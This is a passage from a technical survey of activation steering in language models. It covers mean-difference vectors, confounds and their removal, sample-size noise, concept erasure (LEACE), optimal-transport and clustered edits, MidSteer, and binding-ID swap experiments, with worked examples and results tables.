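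With the skewed dataset, the cosine between the steering vector and the topic direction was 0.849 (1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 that they are perpendicular), so topic made up 72% of the vector's squared length (0.849²). The benchmark score, which combines expression of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. When Xenos and colleagues deleted the topic direction from the vector, the score rose to 0.583. The topic component therefore explains the loss, since the rest of the vector, built from the same skewed examples, worked as well as before.

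Not every leftover is so harmful, because a leftover affects the output only if later layers respond to it. For the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt. Some ended with the answer filled in, some began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and some included worked examples. The vectors pointed in noticeably different directions, so each must have contained something specific to its kind of prompt, but they steered about equally well overall.

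### Matching and balancing the groups

It is best to prevent the confound when writing the prompts. If the prompts are written in matched pairs, any content that both prompts in a pair share cancels in the difference. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation* uses a language model to write such pairs and asks the model to balance them, so that they include young and old men as well as young and old women.

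Pairs can still share a consistent difference that nobody intended. In contrastive activation addition, for example, this could be the answer letter. If "A" always marked the answer that showed the behaviour, the mean difference would contain the vector for "A" minus the vector for "B". This term cancels only if "A" marks that answer in half the questions.

Li and Webb had the same problem with their ABA and ABB patterns, so they used each pair of tokens in both orders. With "dog" and "cat", the third token is "dog" in the ABA prompt and "cat" in the ABB prompt, so the difference contains the rule plus "cat" minus "dog". In the reverse order, the difference contains the rule plus "dog" minus "cat". Averaging over both orders cancels the token vectors exactly.

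If each of 500 random pairs appeared in only one order, the token vectors would cancel only approximately, leaving about $\sqrt{2/500}$, or 6%, of the typical distance between a token's vector and the average token's vector. Single-prompt patching involves no averaging, so Li and Webb chose two prompts with different rules but the same third token, such as "sun cat cat" and "cat sun cat".

Experimenters who work with existing text, such as toxic and non-toxic comments, cannot rewrite it into pairs so easily. They can still balance any attribute they have labels for. In the earlier example, they would average the questions and the statements in each group separately, then weight the two averages equally. Both group means then contain $0.5q$, so the question vector cancels. This weighting adds noise. With 100 prompts per group, 20 of them carry half the weight, which raises the squared sampling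 error by 56% compared with a plain average. If every source prompt is a question and no target prompt is, balancing is impossible and no arithmetic can separate the two attributes.

The remaining option is to clean the vector afterwards. Deleting a known direction works, as the topic experiment showed, but someone has to have labelled the confound. Xenos and colleagues avoid this by using other concepts as a guide. For a class $c$, let $S_c$ be the matrix that describes how its hidden states spread around the average of all class means. For the target class $t$, they compute

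$$A_t = S_t - r \cdot \text{average of } S_c \text{ over the other classes},$$

where $r$ is a weight they choose. The leading eigenvectors of $A_t$ are the directions in which the target's states spread most compared with those of the other classes. They project the steering vector onto a few of these, often 32, and discard the rest. An ordinary attribute such as topic varies within every class, so its direction tends to drop out. On the skewed dataset, the projected vector had a cosine of only 0.071 with the topic direction and scored 0.543, without any topic labels. In their main AxBench tests on three models, the projection raised the score of the plain mean difference by 0.28 to 0.36.

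The method needs data on other concepts, though five to ten concepts gave most of the benefit. Like any projection, it also removes any part of the wanted difference that lies in the discarded directions. For example, if fantasy stories are mostly about castles, removing the direction for castles will also remove part of the direction for fantasy.

### When there is only one group

Sometimes there is no natural source group. For example, someone who wants a model to write fantasy can collect fantasy stories, but fantasy has no opposite. Adding the mean activation of the fantasy stories by itself also adds the common part $b$, which is often the largest part of the vector.

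One sign of its size is the average cosine between the hidden states of unrelated tokens. It would be close to zero if the states were scattered evenly around the origin. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports values above 0.85 around the middle layers in five families of models, although one model, XGLM-4.5B, dips to 0.57. If the states deviate from $b$ independently and by a typical distance $s$, the average cosine is roughly

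$$\frac{\lVert b\rVert^2}{\lVert b\rVert^2 + s^2}.$$

A value of 0.85 then means that $b$ is about 2.4 times as long as a typical deviation. Averaging over many stories shrinks the deviations further but leaves $b$ unchanged. The offset can also hide other structure. For this reason, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) subtract the mean before every geometric measurement they report in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*.

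Adding more of $b$ does harm because each layer rescales its input before using it, so the extra $b$ dilutes everything else. In the original three-entry example, adding the whole target mean $(10, 5, 1)$ to the source state $(10.4, 2.3, 3)$ gives $(20.4, 7.3, 4)$. Relative to the vector's length, the second entry rises from 0.21 to 0.33, while a swap raises it to 0.44. The third entry, which holds this prompt's own content, falls from 0.27 to 0.18, compared with 0.25 after the swap.

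Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, proposed subtracting an estimate of $b$. They average the hidden states over a sample of general text like the model's training data, and use

$$v = \mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{general}}$$

as the steering vector. To illustrate the problem, they had GPT-3.5 write 200 stories in each of three genres (fantasy, science fiction and sports) and averaged GPT-2-XL's hidden states over each set. They then looked up which output tokens each mean favoured most. At layer 29, the uncentred means for all three genres gave the same top five: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After centring, the lists included "enchanted" and "magical" for fantasy, "interstellar" for science fiction, and "victorious" for sports.

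In a steering test on GPT-2 Small, the centred vectors made continuations of a story use more words from the target genre and fewer from the original one. That test compared steered text only with unsteered text, so it does not show how much the centring contributed. Their toxicity test compared steering with and without centring. They gave GPT-2 Small the first halves of toxic comments and steered its continuations with the mean activation over a set of "loving" texts. The centred vector produced less toxic and more positive text than the uncentred one. It also did better than Turner and colleagues' vector from the single pair "Love" and "Hate".

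Centring also helped in tasks with right answers. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged GPT-J's hidden states over prompts that demonstrated a task, such as naming a country's capital, and added the result to the hidden states for prompts without examples. At layer 15, accuracy over six tasks was 45.7% with centring and 29.2% without. Most of the gain came from two tasks, capitals and English-to-French translation. Centring did not help at every layer, and the size of the offset did not predict at which layers it would. The offset was much weaker in the two Llama 2 models they measured than in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, so the benefit may differ between model families.

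Mean-centring removes only what the target texts share with general text, so the vector keeps every feature that sets them apart, intended or not. For example, GPT-3.5 wrote the "loving" texts, and the samples in the paper are rhyming verses, two of which open with "You are the light that brightens my". Their centred mean probably contains verse and GPT-3.5's style as well as love.

A narrower reference group cancels more. ojorgensen (2023), in *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, compares two choices for the sports stories. After subtraction of the general mean, the top tokens included "swirling", "clenched" and "pounding", which suit dramatic stories of many kinds. After subtraction of the mean over stories of various genres, they included "applause", "spectators" and "scoreboard". (Part of that improvement may come from a change of layer, because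 the post gives layer 29 for its lists while the later paper gives layer 1 for the "swirling" list.)

With many groups available, one can use all of them as the reference. Subtracting the average of $K$ group means from one of them gives

$$\mu_t - \mu_{\text{all}} = \frac{K-1}{K}\left(\mu_t - \text{average of the other means}\right),$$

so the direction is the same as for a difference between the target and all the other groups pooled equally. With two groups, the vector is half the usual mean difference. Xenos and colleagues found that this reference consistently worked better on AxBench than a single neutral group. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) uses it for 171 emotions, each represented by a set of stories. It then cleans the vectors by removing the main directions in which hidden states vary on emotionally neutral text, enough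 of them to cover half of that variance.

### Love minus hate

Using an opposite as the reference has a further effect. Let $l$ and $k$ be the vectors that love and hate contribute to the hidden state. Then

$$\mu_{\text{love}} - \mu_{\text{hate}} = (b + l) - (b + k) = l - k.$$

The common part cancels, as it does with mean-centring, but adding the difference removes hate as well as adding love. If the model represents the two as opposite ends of one scale, then $k = -l$ and the difference is $2l$. Otherwise, the edit makes two separate changes. Both are appropriate for a hateful prompt. A neutral prompt has no hate to remove, so the edit leaves it with a negative amount of hate, a state the model may rarely produce by itself.

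Turner and colleagues found that adding the vector for the wanted prompt alone was less effective than adding the difference. That could be because the subtraction removed the offset, because it removed the opposite concept, or both. The toxicity test suggests that removing the offset is enough, since the centred "loving" vector beat "Love" minus "Hate" without subtracting any hate. The comparison is confounded, though, because the centred vector averaged hundreds of texts and the other used a single pair of words. ojorgensen proposed that the offset was an important part of the explanation but had not tested this systematically.

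### How many examples a mean needs

Even perfectly balanced groups leave some noise in the difference. Let $\Sigma_S$ be the within-group covariance of the source group, a matrix that describes how its hidden states vary around their mean. The trace $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_S)$ adds up the variances of all the entries, so it is the expected squared distance of one state from the group mean. Averaging $n_S$ independent states divides every variance by $n_S$. The errors of two independent groups add, so the estimated mean difference $\hat r$ misses the true one, $r$, by an expected squared distance of

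$$E\lVert \hat r - r\rVert^2 = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_S)}{n_S} + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_T)}{n_T}.$$

In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost all of this error is perpendicular to $r$, because $r$ is only one direction among thousands. The error and the true difference then form the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, which gives

$$\cos(\hat r, r) \approx \frac{\lVert r\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert r\rVert^2 + E\lVert \hat r - r\rVert^2}}.$$

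Take hidden states with 4,096 entries, each with variance 1, and a true difference of length 5. Both traces are 4,096. With 100 examples per group, the expected squared error is $2 \times 4096/100 \approx 82$, and the cosine is $5/\sqrt{25 + 82} \approx 0.48$. More examples improve it slowly:

| Examples per group | Cosine with the true difference | Length of the estimate (true length 5) | Cosine between two independent estimates |
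|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 29.1 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 10.3 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 5.8 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 5.1 | 0.97 |

The last column suggests a practical check. An experimenter can't observe the true difference, but can split the data in half and compute the vector from each half. The cosine between the two estimates is about the square of each one's cosine with the true difference, so if the estimates have a cosine of 0.81 with each other, each has a cosine of about 0.9 with the true difference. This check detects noise but not confounds, because a confound such as the excess of questions appears in both halves and makes them agree more.

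In the third column, small samples make the groups look further apart than they are. Statisticians know this problem from genetics, where studies have thousands of measurements per patient but few patients. Chen and Qin (2010), in *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing*, describe an earlier correction that subtracts the expected error from the squared distance between the sample means. Their own statistic multiplies out the squared distance and drops every term that multiplies an observation by itself. The remaining terms, suitably weighted, average to exactly the squared distance between the true means.

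Matched pairs reduce the error. Both prompts in a pair share most of their content, so their hidden states vary together, and the shared variation cancels. If $V$ is the total variance of the differences within pairs, the expected squared error with $n$ pairs is $V/n$, where

$$V = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_S) + \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_T) - 2\operatorname{tr}(C)$$

and $C$ is the covariance between the two members of a pair. The benefit comes from having chosen inputs that match, not from the pairing itself.

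Braun measured how quickly such vectors converge as pairs are added, using 36 sets of paired prompts about a chatbot's behaviour and personality. At layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat, whose hidden states also have 4,096 entries, he computed a reference vector from 500 pairs for each behaviour. He then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 times for each size, and compared their vectors with the reference. For most behaviours, the cosine was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. The vectors converged faster for behaviours that were easier to steer.

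These figures are far better than the 0.48 in the table, but they flatter the small samples a little. The reference is itself an estimate, and each subset came from the same 500 pairs, so the two share some of their noise. For a subset of $m$ pairs, the expected cosine with the reference is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\lVert r\rVert^2 + V/500}{\lVert r\rVert^2 + V/m}}.$$

Even with no true difference, 100 pairs would give a cosine of $\sqrt{100/500} \approx 0.45$. By the formula, a measured cosine of 0.9 at 100 pairs corresponds to about 0.87 with the true difference, and 0.95 at 150 pairs corresponds to about 0.93. The correction is small, so Braun's conclusion that about 150 pairs are enough for most of these behaviours looks reasonable. The 100-pair result implies that $V$ is about 31 times the squared gap. The ratio in the invented example is 328, roughly ten times larger than for Braun's pairs.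 Unpaired groups, or a property with a weaker effect on the hidden state, could need many more examples.

A noisy vector may still steer well. With 100 examples per group in the invented case, a plain swap adds the full true difference, of length 5, plus a random vector of length 9. If random directions have little effect on later layers, the output may change almost as it would with the exact difference. Rescaling the estimate to length 5 would be worse because it would shrink the true difference to 2.4. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares steering methods on Gemma-2-9B-it with up to 144 training examples. The mean difference was one of two methods that kept a relatively large share of their full-data effect with only a few examples.

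## When a shift of means is the smallest sufficient change

Even when both group means are known exactly, one can move the source group's average onto the target group's in many ways. One could replace every state with the target mean, stretch the group while moving it, or move some states a long way and leave the rest unchanged. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) proved in *Representation Surgery* that the mean swap does this with the smallest change to the states.

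An affine edit has the form $s(h) = Wh + b$ for some matrix $W$ and vector $b$, and is applied here only to source states. Among the affine edits that satisfy $E[s(h)] = \mu_{\text{target}}$, the one that minimises the average squared distance $E\lVert s(h) - h\rVert^2$ has $W = I$ and $b = \mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{source}}$.

Their proof uses Lagrange multipliers, but a shorter one takes two lines. Let $D = s(h) - h$ be the change to a source state. The condition on the means fixes its average, $E[D] = r$, where $r$ is the mean difference. Therefore

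$$E\lVert D\rVert^2 = \lVert E[D]\rVert^2 + E\lVert D - E[D]\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \lVert r\rVert^2.$$

The last term before the inequality measures how much the change varies between inputs. It is zero only if every state moves by the same vector, which must then be $r$.

In the three-entry example, $r = (0, 3, 0)$, so a mean swap moves the state by a squared distance of 9 for every input. Moving half the states by 6 in the same direction and leaving the others alone produces the same average shift, but the average squared distance is 18. Affine concept editing sets the second entry to exactly 5, so states that start at 1.7 and 2.3 move by 3.3 and 2.7, for an average squared distance of 9.09. Replacing each state with the target mean gives an average squared distance of 9 plus the source group's total variance.

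The proof does not assume that the edit is affine, so no nonlinear edit can do better. If the source states do not vary in every direction, as always happens when the sample has fewer examples than each state has entries, several matrices $W$ give this same edit on the sample and differ only on other states. Choosing $W = I$ applies the same shift to every state.

### Equal means and linear classifiers

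The requirement that the group means match comes from concept erasure, a set of methods for removing a property from hidden states so that a classifier cannot detect it. In 2023, Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced an erasure method called LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). They proved that a linear predictor cannot use a property if and only if the group means are equal.

When two groups have equal means, no linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant score, provided the loss is convex, like the logistic and squared losses used to train most probes. The average of a linear score $\beta \cdot h + \alpha$ over a group equals the score at the group's mean, so both groups have the same average score. Because the loss is convex, the loss at this average is never more than the average loss within each group. Replacing every score with the shared average therefore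 does at least as well as the original predictor.

LEACE works without knowing which group an input belongs to. It applies one affine map to all states and, among the maps that make the means equal, picks the one that moves the states least. For two groups the formula simplifies to

$$h' = h - \frac{r^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{r^\top \Sigma^{-1} r}\, r,$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of all the states together. The fraction estimates from the state itself how much of the mean difference it contains, and the map subtracts that much. Every state moves along $r$, even though the estimate uses a different direction, $\Sigma^{-1}r$.

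Erasure needs no such estimate if the labels are known. In a blog post for EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, Belrose showed that the best edit for two equally large groups adds $r/2$ to every source state and subtracts $r/2$ from every target state. This holds even if the distance weights some directions more heavily than others. The edit moves both group means to their midpoint, whereas a mean swap adds $r$ to every source state and leaves the target states unchanged.

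The choice between the two depends on the purpose. Singh and colleagues point out that a model that can no longer tell toxic from non-toxic text might write more toxic text than before. To reduce toxicity, one should move toxic states toward the non-toxic group.

### Choosing a direction without knowing the model's own

In another post for EleutherAI, Belrose also gave an argument about the edit's effect. Suppose the later layers read the property through a linear score $\beta \cdot h + \alpha$. The experimenter does not know $\beta$, and the property the model uses may not match the labels exactly. For example, human misconceptions may affect the labels for true and false statements but not the property the model uses.

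Belrose assumes only that the model's score predicts the labels better than a constant would. Extending the argument about convex losses shows that such a score must be higher on average for the target group than for the source group, so $\beta \cdot r > 0$. Conversely, if $\beta \cdot r > 0$, the score satisfies the assumption when given a suitable scale and constant.

Adding a unit vector $u$ to the state changes the score by $\beta \cdot u$. If the experimenter knew $\beta$, the best choice would be to move along it. Without that knowledge, moving in any direction other than that of $r$ lowers the score for at least one $\beta$ the assumption allows, because the move has a component perpendicular to $r$, and the assumption does not restrict which way $\beta$ points there.

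For example, let $u = (0, 0.8, 0.6)$ and let the model's $\beta$ be $(0, 1, -2)$. The assumption holds, since $\beta \cdot r = 3$, but the edit changes the score by $0.8 - 1.2 = -0.4$. A step of the same length along $r$ raises it by 1. The mean difference is therefore the only direction that raises the score for every $\beta$ the assumption allows.

Belrose used this to explain why Marks and Tegmark could steer models with mean differences in 2023. However, the guarantee covers only the sign of the effect. The edit hardly moves the score if $\beta \cdot r$ is close to zero, and the argument does not apply if later layers use the property nonlinearly.

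### What equal means leave open

The shift is sufficient only in the sense that it makes the means equal. The theorem is about distances between hidden states, not the model's output. Half the shift may be enough to flip an answer, and even a full shift has no effect on the output if later layers don't use $r$. The theorem also applies to the whole mean difference, including any part due to confounds.

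The groups can still be told apart after their means are made equal. Suppose one entry of the hidden state is always 0 or 1, and is 1 for 20% of source inputs and 80% of target inputs. Guessing the group from this entry is right 80% of the time. The swap adds the mean difference of 0.6 to the source values, which become 0.6 and 1.6, while the target values remain 0 and 1. The means are now equal, so a linear predictor cannot use the entry to lower its average logistic loss. But checking whether the value is a whole number identifies the group every time. Even a cut-off at 0.8 is right 80% of the time, because the guarantee is about average loss, not accuracy.

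Belrose warns that the edit that moves both groups halfway can make the property easier for a neural network to recover. In preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the edited states often recovered it better than networks trained on the originals. The danger is smaller in steering because the model's weights are fixed, so it cannot learn to exploit the traces the edit leaves.

### Matching the spread as well

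A plain shift also leaves the source group's covariance unchanged. Singh and colleagues therefore solved a second problem, in which the edited source group must match both the mean and the covariance of the target group. The affine edit that moves the states least is

$$h' = \mu_T + W(h - \mu_S), \qquad W = \Sigma_S^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_S^{1/2}\,\Sigma_T\,\Sigma_S^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_S^{-1/2},$$

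where $S$ and $T$ stand for source and target. With a single entry, $W$ is just $\sigma_T/\sigma_S$, the stretching factor from the refined swap described earlier. With many entries, it also changes the correlations between them. If the covariances are equal, the middle factor is $(\Sigma^2)^{1/2} = \Sigma$, so $W = I$ and the edit is a plain mean swap.

The two conditions alone do not fully determine this map, although Singh and colleagues remark that they do. With equal covariances, $W = -I$ also satisfies them, by reflecting every state through the group's mean. Minimising the distance rules out this reflection.

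The same formula appears in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. If both groups are Gaussian and the cost is squared distance, this edit is the optimal map. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, give its cost as

$$\lVert r\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_S) + \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_T) - 2\operatorname{tr}\Big(\big(\Sigma_S^{1/2}\,\Sigma_T\,\Sigma_S^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big).$$

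The first term is the mean squared change made by the plain shift, and the rest is the amount added by changing the spread. For a single entry, the added amount is $(\sigma_T - \sigma_S)^2$, so spreads of 0.5 and 1 raise the total from 9 to 9.25. Nothing is added when the covariances are equal. The plain shift is also optimal for non-Gaussian groups, by the two-line proof, as long as the target distribution is the source distribution shifted without any other change.

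Covariances are much harder to estimate than means. For hidden states with 4,096 entries, a mean has 4,096 numbers and a covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct ones. If there are fewer examples than entries, $\Sigma_S$ has no inverse, so the formula does not work without modification.

### The tests of 2024

Singh and colleagues first tested both edits on short biographies from the web, labelled by gender and by one of 28 professions. They represented each biography by one vector from a model's last layer, compressing Llama 2's vectors to 768 entries. They moved the vectors for men toward those for women and then trained a classifier to predict the profession. To measure bias, they compared how often the classifier correctly identified men and women in each profession, then took the root mean square of the differences across all professions.

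| Model | No edit | LEACE | Means matched | Means and covariances matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.155 | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.093 |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.093 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.143 | 0.133 | 0.139 | 0.085 |

These edits lowered accuracy on professions by at most 1.6 percentage points. Matching the means removed 44% of the gap in GPT-2 but only 3% in Llama 2. The theory allows this, because the mean activations for men and women can be equal overall but still differ among nurses. The experiment tested what a new classifier could learn from the edited vectors. It did not continue any model's computation from them, so it does not show how the edit changes a model's behaviour.

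Matching covariances as well as means did not always help. Singh and colleagues tested both edits on tweets in African-American and Standard American English, making dialect more predictive of sentiment across ten settings. At the most skewed setting, the gap between dialects was 0.193 without an edit, 0.069 with the means matched and 0.086 with the covariances matched too. Matching the means alone gave the smaller gap in seven of the ten settings.

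Their third experiment edited a model as it generated text. They prompted GPT-2 Large with the openings of 10,000 non-toxic texts and generated 25 continuations for each. At each step, they edited the last hidden state only if it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one, since no labels exist during generation. They also tried editing every state. The table gives the toxicity of the worst continuation (averaged over prompts), the share classified as toxic, and two perplexities, which measure how surprising a text is to a model (lower is better). The first is a larger model's perplexity on the continuations, and the second is the edited model's perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text.

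| Edit | States edited | Worst toxicity | Share toxic | Perplexity of continuations | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.66 | 22.6 |
| Means | closer to toxic mean | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.00 | 22.72 |
| Means and covariances | closer to toxic mean | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| Means | all | 0.28 | 0.11 | 32.4 | 23.65 |
| Means and covariances | all | 0.17 | 0.03 | 36.44 | 54.0 |

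Covariance matching reduced toxicity further but made the text somewhat less fluent. However, a plain shift of every state did about as well as selective covariance matching, so the extra reduction may come as much from a stronger edit as from matching the covariance. Both edits did worse than DExperts, an older method that requires extra training. DExperts scored 0.21 and 0.02 on the toxicity measures, with a perplexity of 27.15.

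Applying the edit without the theorem's restriction to source states badly damages the model's handling of harmless text, as the last row shows. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) use a gradual version of Singh and colleagues' selection. For each token, a logistic regression estimates the probability $g$ that the state belongs with the source group rather than with a set of neutral texts. A mean swap gated by $g$ becomes $h' = h + g\,r$. They report that such gates consistently improved the trade-off between reducing toxicity and preserving the model's other abilities.

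### Transport maps since 2024

In theory, a map that matches the groups' spreads as well as their means should be better whenever the spreads differ, as they did in the toxicity data of Rodríguez and colleagues. Their transport map shifts and stretches each entry separately, which avoids estimating a full covariance matrix. For each entry, they sort the source and target values, pair them in order, and fit a straight line to the pairs. They compared this map with a plain shift on toxicity and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

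| Test | No edit | Plain shift | Shift and stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations, Gemma2-2B | 4.17% | 0.54% | 0.56% |
| Toxic continuations, Llama3-8B | 5.80% | 1.38% | 1.35% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy, Gemma2-2B | 21.05% | 25.07% | 26.00% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy, Llama3-8B | 25.46% | 32.88% | 33.22% |

The plain shift produced nearly all of the improvement. Only the TruthfulQA gain on Gemma was larger than the variation between runs. Stretching had a clearer benefit for making Gemma write about a given subject, such as football. With stretching, the subject appeared most often at a strength of about 1, as the theory predicts, whereas the plain shift needed about 2.5. Someone using the stretched map would therefore have less need to search for the right strength.

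### Several local shifts

A single shift could also be wrong because the source group is a mixture. Toxic comments include insults, threats and obscenities, whose hidden states may lie in different regions and need different shifts. Abdullaev and colleagues' method, CHaRS, divides each group into clusters and uses optimal transport to match source clusters with nearby target clusters. Each source cluster gets its own shift toward a weighted average of its matched target clusters. CHaRS then moves a new hidden state by a mixture of these shifts, giving more weight to those of the nearest clusters.

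In toxicity tests, CHaRS did better than Rodríguez and colleagues' stretched map. The share of toxic continuations fell from 0.67% to 0.53% on Gemma2-2B, from 1.93% to 1.23% on Llama3-8B and from 1.80% to 1.03% on Qwen2.5-7B, but scores on a test of general knowledge were slightly lower. When an image generator was steered toward a sketch style, 44 people comparing pairs of images judged CHaRS the better match to the style 79% of the time. Giving each cluster its own spread brought no further improvement. These experiments did not include the plain shift.

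Makarov (2026) makes that comparison in *One Vector or Many?*. He first proves that the average of the cluster shifts, weighted by cluster size, always equals the mean difference, however the clusters are matched, because the cluster centres on each side average to that group's mean. For example, if three quarters of the source states move by 2 and the rest by 6, the average shift is $0.75 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 6 = 3$. The local shifts have an average squared length of 12, compared with 9 for the plain shift, as the theorem requires of any edit that treats inputs differently.

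CHaRS can therefore differ from a plain shift only if the mixing weights differ from the cluster sizes, and with the settings in its published code, they hardly differ. The clusters consist of averages over whole texts, and any single token is about equally far from every cluster, so all tokens receive almost the same mixture. Makarov ran CHaRS and the plain shift at every layer of two small models, using two strengths. In all eight comparisons, the methods were equivalent to within 10% on toxicity and 2% on perplexity.

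He then built a version that treats tokens differently. It groups individual tokens into 32 clusters and puts most of the weight on the nearest ones. At strength 1, it was not significantly better than the plain shift. At strength 3, it left 39% less toxicity than the plain shift on Gemma and 61% less on Granite, an IBM model, though the plain shift had already removed most of the toxicity at that strength. Two other toxicity classifiers confirmed the gain on Granite, but only one confirmed it on Gemma. The new version also produced more fluent text than a plain shift strong enough to reduce toxicity to the same level.

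Even this gain may not come from treating tokens differently. As a control, Makarov used the same clusters to build an edit that adds nearly the same vector to every token, but that vector is not the mean difference. On both models, toxicity was about 30% lower with this edit than with the plain shift. So the mean difference, which matches the means with the least movement, was not the constant vector that reduced toxicity most.

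Other recent methods also let the shift depend on the state. *Kernelized Activation Steering* derives a shift that reduces to the mean difference in its simplest, linear case. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) treats hidden states as points on a sphere and moves them along it. On four models, it reports better results than earlier steering methods in nearly all tests of helpfulness, truthfulness and toxicity. Given Makarov's result, comparing such methods with the best constant vector would be informative.

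### MidSteer and switching between concepts

A mean swap needs to know which inputs belong to the source group. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, look for a single affine map that can run on every input and still replace one concept with another. Let $a$ be the covariance between the hidden state and a 0-or-1 label for the source concept, and $t$ the same for the target concept. Each is a scaled mean difference between the inputs that have the concept and those that do not. MidSteer requires the edited states to vary with the source label as the original states varied with the target label, and moves them as little as possible otherwise. For one pair of concepts, the solution is

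$$h' = h + \frac{a^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{a^\top \Sigma^{-1} a}\,(t - a).$$

The fraction estimates how strongly the source concept is present, and the map exchanges that much of it for the target concept. Setting $t = 0$ gives LEACE. If every input has exactly one of the two concepts, then $t = -a$, and the map becomes a reflection that also turns target inputs into source inputs. Gaintseva and colleagues call this case LEACE-Switch. MidSteer avoids this reversal when much of the data has neither concept.

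MidSteer, LEACE-Switch and a simple reflection along the mean difference all changed horses into motorcycles in an image generator about equally well. When the prompt already asked for a motorcycle, MidSteer left the image's motorcycle score at 70.7, while the other two lowered it to about 53 and produced horses instead. A mean swap restricted to horse prompts would avoid this problem because it would not edit the motorcycle prompts.

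Gaintseva and colleagues tested switching toxicity to helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat. At five times its default strength, MidSteer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 and left the helpfulness score unchanged. The lowest toxicity scores were 0.344 with LEACE-Switch and 0.369 with the simple reflection. The reflection is their version of standard steering, but it reverses each state's own component along the mean difference, whereas a mean swap adds a fixed vector. The experiment therefore supports MidSteer over other maps that run on every input, but doesn't show whether MidSteer would beat a mean swap applied only to toxic inputs.

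## Tests on tasks with one right answer

An edit can lower a toxicity score by removing toxicity or by damaging the text in some other way. Tasks with one right answer help distinguish these cases. If a mean swap works on such a task, the model should give a specific wrong answer, the one that would be right for the other group. A damaged model would seldom give that answer by accident.

### Who lives where

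Feng and Steinhardt's experiment, described earlier, is an early test of this kind. The prompt places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To answer a question about Bob, the model has to keep track of which country goes with which name. Psychologists call this the binding problem.

Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model adds matching tags, which they call binding IDs, to the two halves of each pair. On this account, the hidden states for a name $e$ and a country $a$ in the $k$-th pair are

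$$h_{\text{name}} = f(e) + u_k, \qquad h_{\text{country}} = g(a) + v_k,$$

where $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the tags. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag goes with Bob's. In the mean difference between countries in second place and countries in first place, $g(a)$ cancels, which leaves $v_2 - v_1$. The swap should therefore exchange the tags but not the countries, which would explain why the edited model placed Alice in Bangkok. Exchanging the names' tags should have the same effect.

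They tested both swaps on LLaMA-30B, an early Meta model, with 100 prompts, asking about each person in turn. They measured accuracy against the original pairing, comparing only the two candidate answers and correcting for the model's tendency to favour the country that comes later.

| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
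| Exchange the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the names' tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors on the countries | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors on the names | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors on both | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The single swaps brought accuracy down to 0.03 or less, far below the 0.5 or so that guessing between two answers would give. The model was therefore consistently choosing the other person's city. The random vectors were as long as the real differences, which shows that an edit of this size reverses the answer only in some directions.

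In the double swap, the second swap undid the first, which makes sense if the answer depends on whether the tags match. This result excludes two further explanations. If a single swap worked by breaking the link between names and countries, a second swap should have broken it at least as badly. If each swap pushed the model directly toward the other city, two should have pushed harder.

Swapping the names' tags worked even though "Alice" comes before "France" in the prompt. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the state for "Alice" cannot contain anything about France. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that the model can still use such a state later as an address for finding the value. A probe would not detect the country in the name's state, even though editing that state changes the answer.

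Feng and Steinhardt also tested whether the tags were just positions in the text. LLaMA applies position information when attention compares tokens, so they could change where a stored state appeared to be in the prompt without altering the state. When they moved the two names past each other, the answers hardly changed. Moving the countries slightly favoured the later country, whichever person the question was about.

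Another test erased the distinction instead of reversing it. Subtracting the differences from the second pair gave both pairs the same tags, and accuracy fell to chance. Adding new vectors to the two pairs restored accuracy, as long as those vectors were far enough apart. Mixtures of the measured differences worked, even with negative weights.

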